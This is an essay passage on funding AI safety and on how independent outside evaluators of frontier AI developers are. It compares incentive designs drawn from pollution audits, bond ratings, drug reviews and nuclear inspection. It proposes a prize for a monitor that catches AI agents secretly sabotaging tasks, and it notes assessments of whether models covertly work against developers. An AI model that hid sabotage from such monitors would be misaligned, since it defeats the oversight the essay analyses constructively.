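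Bengio and colleagues suggested advance market commitments for unsolved safety problems, and the Institute for Progress proposed prizes. Both would need a definition of success precise enough to determine when to pay. Doctors can count cases to tell whether a vaccine protects children, but it is much harder to tell whether a safety method has worked.

One of the more suitable products would be a monitor that notices when an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its task. Suppose donors promise $500 million for one that meets these conditions:

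- It catches at least 95% of harmful actions hidden among ordinary work.
- It raises no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless actions.
- It adds no more than 5% to the computing power that the agents use.
- It works on models from several developers, including models its inventor has never seen.

Without the limit on false alarms, a monitor could pass by blocking everything. Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would cause more than ten million interruptions a month, while a rate of one in 100,000 would cause about ten thousand. The limit on computing power matters because developers will not want a monitor that makes their agents much more expensive. OpenAI's current system uses roughly 20%.

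An inventor could still pass by luck. On a test with 300 hidden actions, a monitor that catches 92% of such actions on average has about a 3% chance of scoring 95% or more. If its inventor could enter 20 slightly different versions, each with an independent 3% chance, the probability that at least one would pass is about 46%. With 3,000 hidden actions, the chance of a lucky pass is close to zero. The organisers should therefore use large tests and limit the number of entries.

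The organisers should make inventors hand over their monitor before the examiners write the hidden actions, so that they can't train it for the test. The examiners could then give a separate team several months to find harmful actions the monitor misses, and pay them for each new kind they discover. This would imitate a determined opponent better than a fixed list of questions.

Even a well-run test would measure performance only against the models that exist at the time. A later model might hide its actions in ways nobody had thought to test. Donors could give inventors a reason to look for methods that last by spreading out the payments. Suppose they pay $100 million when a monitor first passes and another $100 million after each of the next four years in which it still passes on the newest models, stopping at the first failure. After passing the first test, a monitor with a 90% chance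 of passing each later test would earn its inventor about $410 million in total on average, and one with a 50% chance about $194 million.

The money should also depend on use. Vaccine makers needed factories, but anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so the obstacle would be persuading developers to run the monitor. Donors could release the fund in proportion to how much of the frontier developers' agent activity the monitor covers, and require the inventor to license it cheaply. Developers should pay a small part of the price, as countries that received doses did under the vaccine scheme. Kremer and colleagues see such payments as a useful check that a product still far from completion meets users' needs and not only the written specification.

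If the inventor is a frontier developer, it should receive nothing from the commitment for using the monitor on its own agents, because it would probably have built one without the subsidy.

Companies would try to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn that a company with an almost finished product may lobby for requirements that fit its own approach and exclude its rivals'. A frontier developer would have the same incentive and far more technical knowledge than most officials. Donors could ask several groups to design competing commitments and keep anyone with a stake in an entry off the judging panels.

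Delay is a bigger problem for AI commitments than it was for vaccines. A working group published a detailed plan for vaccine commitments in 2005, but donors did not invite the first bids until 2010. An AI commitment that took five years to arrange might set a standard for systems no longer in use. Donors could move faster by starting with a smaller sum and a narrow target, then adding commitments as they learned which tests proved reliable.

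A commitment would probably not work for general alignment research, because nobody can yet write a test that would show that a system far more capable than people will act as they intend. A large reward for passing an inadequate test could be harmful, since developers might treat the winning method as proof of safety and release models they would otherwise have held back. Until there is a better test, funders would do better to give grants and judge the research as it proceeds.

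### Where public money is likely to add most

The case for public money is strongest for work that many parties can use and that no developer could profit from alone. Methods for measuring safety fit this description well, as NACA's handling requirements did. So do tools for verifying agreements between companies or countries. Training new researchers also fits, and it reduces the risk that public grants merely raise pay. Exploratory alignment research qualifies too, if funders spread the money over competing approaches and accept that many will fail.

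The case for public money is weakest for work that a developer would do for its own benefit, such as making a model reliable for customers or protecting its own code from its agents. For safeguards that protect outsiders, rules remain a better remedy than subsidies, because subsidies would be more likely to replace the developer's own money.

Some research falls between these cases because it helps a developer somewhat, but not enough for the developer to pay the whole cost. For this research, a government could match any increase in a developer's safety spending over earlier years. A developer that raised its spending from $100 million last year to $120 million this year would receive $20 million. The scheme would need audited accounts and a common definition of safety work, or developers could collect the subsidy by relabelling research they were already doing.

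## Can an evaluator be paid by the company it evaluates?

Matching subsidies, certificates and legal standards all depend on someone outside the developer checking what it did. Developers could pay for that check themselves, as companies pay the accountants who audit their books. But an evaluator who wants to keep a client may go easy on it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, and ignored signs of fraud.

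### An evaluator that is also a business partner

In September 2026, Anthropic announced embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. They will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess the models' alignment and test the safeguards. Accenture may also work with other developers, and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic favours pooled or public funding but considers the work too urgent to wait for it, so for now it pays Accenture itself.

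Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint group to help other companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. TechInformed reported that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture as the tool's largest deployment.

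Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies to use Claude, and a damning report would make Claude harder to sell. This conflict would remain even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. This may give it little reason to favour one over the other, but it still gains whenever businesses trust AI enough to buy more of it. NPR points out that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the conflict.

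The same position gives Accenture useful knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice. If Claude kept making mistakes at a bank where Accenture had installed it, the bank would blame Accenture too. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to find ordinary faults, but much less reason to look for rare dangers to people who are not its clients.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to AFP, their minimum conditions are that frontier developers do not own or govern the evaluator, that it has no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depends on what it finds. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A developer could still pay a fixed fee under these conditions, so the researchers evidently worried more about other business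 ties than about the fee itself.

### OpenAI's assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The limits in the table come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

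| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
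| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He considers all four projects worthwhile, but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would be the main job of an embedded evaluator, because outsiders who test a finished model cannot do it. The agreements may grow, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks as a pilot, which both sides intend to follow with about eight weeks of work and deeper access in early 2027.

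Apollo's terms show how a developer can influence a report without paying for a favourable one. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

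These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and from careless disclosures that could harm its security. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm, and only internal messages could prove it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read Slack, the company's messaging system. If OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, the public would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but not what.

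OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Responding to NPR, OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give it time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

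OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October may make employees more reluctant to talk. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

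The two accounts do not settle why OpenAI fired the researchers. A company has to punish real leaks, or employees could use an evaluator's access as an excuse for them. But an employee who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably avoid them all. A written rule protecting disclosures to named evaluators would help both sides, as long as it also specified which information employees must withhold.

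### METR's independence without payment

METR refuses developers' money and, according to CNBC, took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. It still did not control its time or access. Its investigators initially had only two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

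NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four, even though it had already reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that developers have all the bargaining power because no law requires them to give evaluators access.

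An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, whether or not the developer pays it. METR disclosed in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that some of the people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of those staff.

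*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. That would mean he had no board seat to protect during the investigation, but it doesn't show when discussions about the seat began.

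Some ties between evaluators and companies are hard to avoid in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Excluding all of them would leave independent evaluators who are easy to fool. It is more practical to exclude people only from decisions in which they have a stake.

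### Ties through donors

If neither developers nor customers pay an evaluator, donors usually do. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that donor funding creates ties too. He finds that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wrote AEF-1, depend on charities linked to the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where they expect to do the most good. Some of the billionaires behind these charities also invest in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust an oil inspector with similar connections to the oil industry.

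Such a tie is weaker than a contract. A developer can drop an evaluator after a harsh report, whereas a donor would have to notice the report, connect it with the value of some shares, and then cut a grant meant to reduce risks from AI. Donors can still influence which risks evaluators study, and a few large ones could close down an organisation without meaning to suppress anything. Bak-Coleman argues that the funding structure matters more than anyone's intentions, even if donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, because evaluators need the public to trust them.

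After his first article, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. Under this standard, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several gaps:

- AEF-1's employment check covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor now, but not those who left recently or are discussing a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.
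- A competitor's stake in the evaluator must be disclosed, but nothing expressly stops the competitor from controlling it.
- The standard cannot remove the pressure that comes from wanting access to the next model.
- Donors may hold stakes in AI companies that nobody discloses.

Bak-Coleman's examples show that the gaps matter in practice. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team was working there at the time. He links to METR's own disclosures about the talks, so METR does not seem to have hidden them. A better rule would have kept that person off the assessment. Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a standard should address the possibility.

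The Forum could close most of these gaps by rewriting its checklist, but not the gap on future access, because developers decide which evaluators get access. Other industries have tried changing who pays, who chooses the evaluator and who employs it, and some have measured the results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India where many factories must have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. The factories used to choose and pay the auditors, who sent their reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old system and made these changes for the rest over two years:

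- A random draw decided which auditor would visit each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditors, so they received nothing from the plant.
- The organisers fixed the fee in advance, at a level that covered proper measurements.
- Technical staff measured some of the same chimneys and drains again soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these re-checks.

Auditors under the old system reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was about 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had really measured them.

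Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Pollution also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varies across plants), mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

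The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the central fund, because the organisers made the changes together. No group of plants had central payment while still choosing its auditors, or random assignment without re-checks. The fixed fee could also have helped by itself, since some plants had been paying less than an honest audit costs. A government that copied only the central fund would have no good reason to expect the same result.

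The comparison with AI has other limits. A technician can return to a chimney and take a second reading within days, but evaluators don't agree on how to measure whether a model would act against its developer. A second team could still check part of an evaluation by repeating a random sample of its tests on the same version of the model. Gujarat's regulator could also punish or close a plant after reading an honest report. Without a similar threat, a developer might receive an honest report and do nothing.

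### Bond ratings

A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay the money it borrows by selling bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of nearly 800 bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P began charging issuers four years after Moody's did. While only Moody's charged them, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose mainly where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it expected larger fees or because the company's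 credit was weaker.

A general change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so the study is good evidence that payment influenced the ratings. It does not prove that the new ratings were less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. It also cannot completely separate the effect of being paid by the issuer from the effect of being chosen by it, because an issuer that pays for a rating can also threaten to stop paying.

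Charging the readers of evaluations instead would be difficult. One common explanation for why credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without subscribing. AI evaluations would face the same free-rider problem, because deployers and the public could read them without paying.

A second evaluator with a different source of income may help. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings followed companies' credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors, began to rate the same companies. Similarly, Accenture might report more carefully on Anthropic if it knew that METR, with its own funding and good access, could contradict it. This would work only if both examined some of the same questions.

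### Fees for reviewing drugs

Since 1992 Congress has allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge the companies whose drugs it reviews. The fee for a full new drug application is now more than $4 million, and these fees provide roughly two-thirds of the money for reviewing human drugs. A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, and it cannot take the application to another American regulator.

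The fees paid for more reviewers, and decisions came faster. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001 (*Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, 2002). The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.1% to 3.5%, a difference too small to show that reviews had become worse. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000 (*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, 2008).

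But in return for the companies' fees, the FDA agreed to decide most applications by fixed deadlines, and it negotiates these goals with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. These drugs later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times.

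FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this finding. Reviewers may also leave their hardest cases until last, in which case some of those drugs would have caused problems even without a deadline. Still, the study identifies a subtle way for payers to influence an evaluator without buying a favourable decision, by using their money to bargain for shorter reviews.

AI evaluators already have too little time. If a law funded them through fees from developers, the developers would probably ask for fast decisions in return, and could fairly point out that models become outdated within months. Legislators could set deadlines but let evaluators extend them whenever important tests were unfinished, to avoid forcing premature approvals.

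### Inspectors who work at the reactor

The closest precedent for embedded evaluation is the resident inspector at an American nuclear power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally assigns at least two of its employees to each site with an operating reactor. They walk around the plant, watch tests, attend meetings and read the operator's records of faults. The operators pay for the system indirectly, because the law requires the NRC to recover almost all its budget from fees, which come to around $5 million a year for each reactor.

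Federal rules give resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees. The operator must provide them with free office space, and its staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The operator can't choose or remove the inspectors. The NRC publishes their inspection reports and moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

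OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, need permission to talk to most employees. Nuclear operators also have secrets, some of them useful to terrorists, but vetting inspectors and making disclosure a crime protect those secrets without letting operators decide what inspectors may see. AI developers worry more about competitors, but confidentiality rules and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival would address much of that concern.

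Nobody has tested resident inspection by introducing it at some plants and not at others, so its contribution to nuclear safety is uncertain. It also does not always catch serious damage early. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The hole had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a check of the lid largely to spare its owner the cost. Even if an evaluator has a government salary, full access and no fear of dismissal, its superiors may still put the company's finances first.

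### Who pays, who chooses, who can dismiss and who may publish

In these cases, an evaluator's independence depends on three powers besides payment, though people often treat it as a question about payment. Companies in different industries hold different combinations of these powers.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Can the company dismiss it? | Who gets the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
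| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes, by hiring another next time | The regulator | Many false passes |
| Gujarat, new system | A central fund | A random draw | No | The regulator | About 80% fewer false passes, and less pollution |
| Bond ratings after 1974 | The issuer | Mostly the issuer | It can stop paying | Investors | Higher ratings |
| Drug review | The applicant, through compulsory fees | Congress gives the job to the FDA | No | The FDA, which publishes much of it | Faster decisions, with more problems near deadlines |
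| Resident inspectors | The operator, through compulsory fees | The NRC | No | The NRC, which publishes it | Full access, but no clear measure of the effect |

An evaluator can have a financial incentive to soften its report on a developer that pays it. Suppose the evaluator expects to earn $40 million in profit from future work for the developer, and an honest but harsh report would make it 30 percentage points more likely to lose that work. The harsh report then has an expected cost of $12 million. If a softened report has a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the evaluator $50 million in other business, softening the report has an expected cost of only $5 million.

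If a pooled fund pays the $40 million but the developer still chooses the evaluator, the calculation doesn't change. If someone else chooses, and ignores how harsh the last report was, honesty costs the evaluator nothing, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to encourage it. Re-checks can also work on their own if they raise the chance of exposure to 30%, because dishonesty then has an expected cost of $15 million and honesty becomes the better choice.

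Other business between the two companies can undo this. Suppose the evaluator also earns $100 million by helping clients use the developer's models, and a harsh report would reduce that by a tenth. If an honest report had to be harsh, the evaluator would lose $10 million by writing it, no matter who chose the evaluator or paid for the evaluation. This is the problem with Accenture, and neither a pooled fund nor random assignment would remove it unless the rules also excluded firms with such ties.

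The evidence most strongly supports taking away the company's power to choose and dismiss its evaluator. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when plants lost both powers, though re-checks and better fees also contributed. The FDA and NRC cases suggest that companies can fund their evaluator if they must pay regardless of the result and cannot switch to another. The bond study is the best evidence for the narrower claim that payment also matters, but the issuers in that study paid voluntarily.

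Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on licensed evaluators, makes a similar point about AI. He told CNBC that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. Licensing would help only if the government revoked the licences of lenient evaluators.

None of these studies tested the effect of letting evaluators publish. Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator under both systems, and rating agencies published their ratings before and after the change. The argument for letting evaluators publish rests on what happens when they cannot. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to release its findings, and some of the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf had no duty to report what they knew. An evaluator with no right to publish and no regulator to inform has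 to rely on the developer to act on its report.

Developers will always need to keep some things secret, such as a method for bypassing a model's safeguards. The dispute is over who decides what to redact. A referee whom neither side can dismiss could rule on each redaction within a few days, and the evaluator could publish the number of redactions it opposed. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is a useful start, but OpenAI still decides what is confidential.

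Random assignment would be harder for embedded evaluators than for pollution auditors. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and only some of them could examine a frontier developer from the inside. A new team would also need months to learn how the company works. An outside body could instead appoint each evaluator for two or three years and then rotate it, as the NRC rotates its inspectors. If each company had two evaluators on overlapping terms, one would always know the company well, and each could re-check part of the other's work.

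Anthropic could do some of this without a new law or a pooled fund. It could deposit Accenture's whole fee with an independent trustee at the start of each term, and agree that only the trustee may end the contract early. It could also let the trustee choose the next evaluator from a list of firms that have no other significant business with Anthropic. Anthropic would still pay for the evaluation, but it could no longer reward a mild report with the next contract.

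A private agreement cannot fully solve the problem of access, because the developer can refuse to renew it. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants have a legal right to enter, so their access does not depend on pleasing the operator. Until AI evaluators have a similar right, they will have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.
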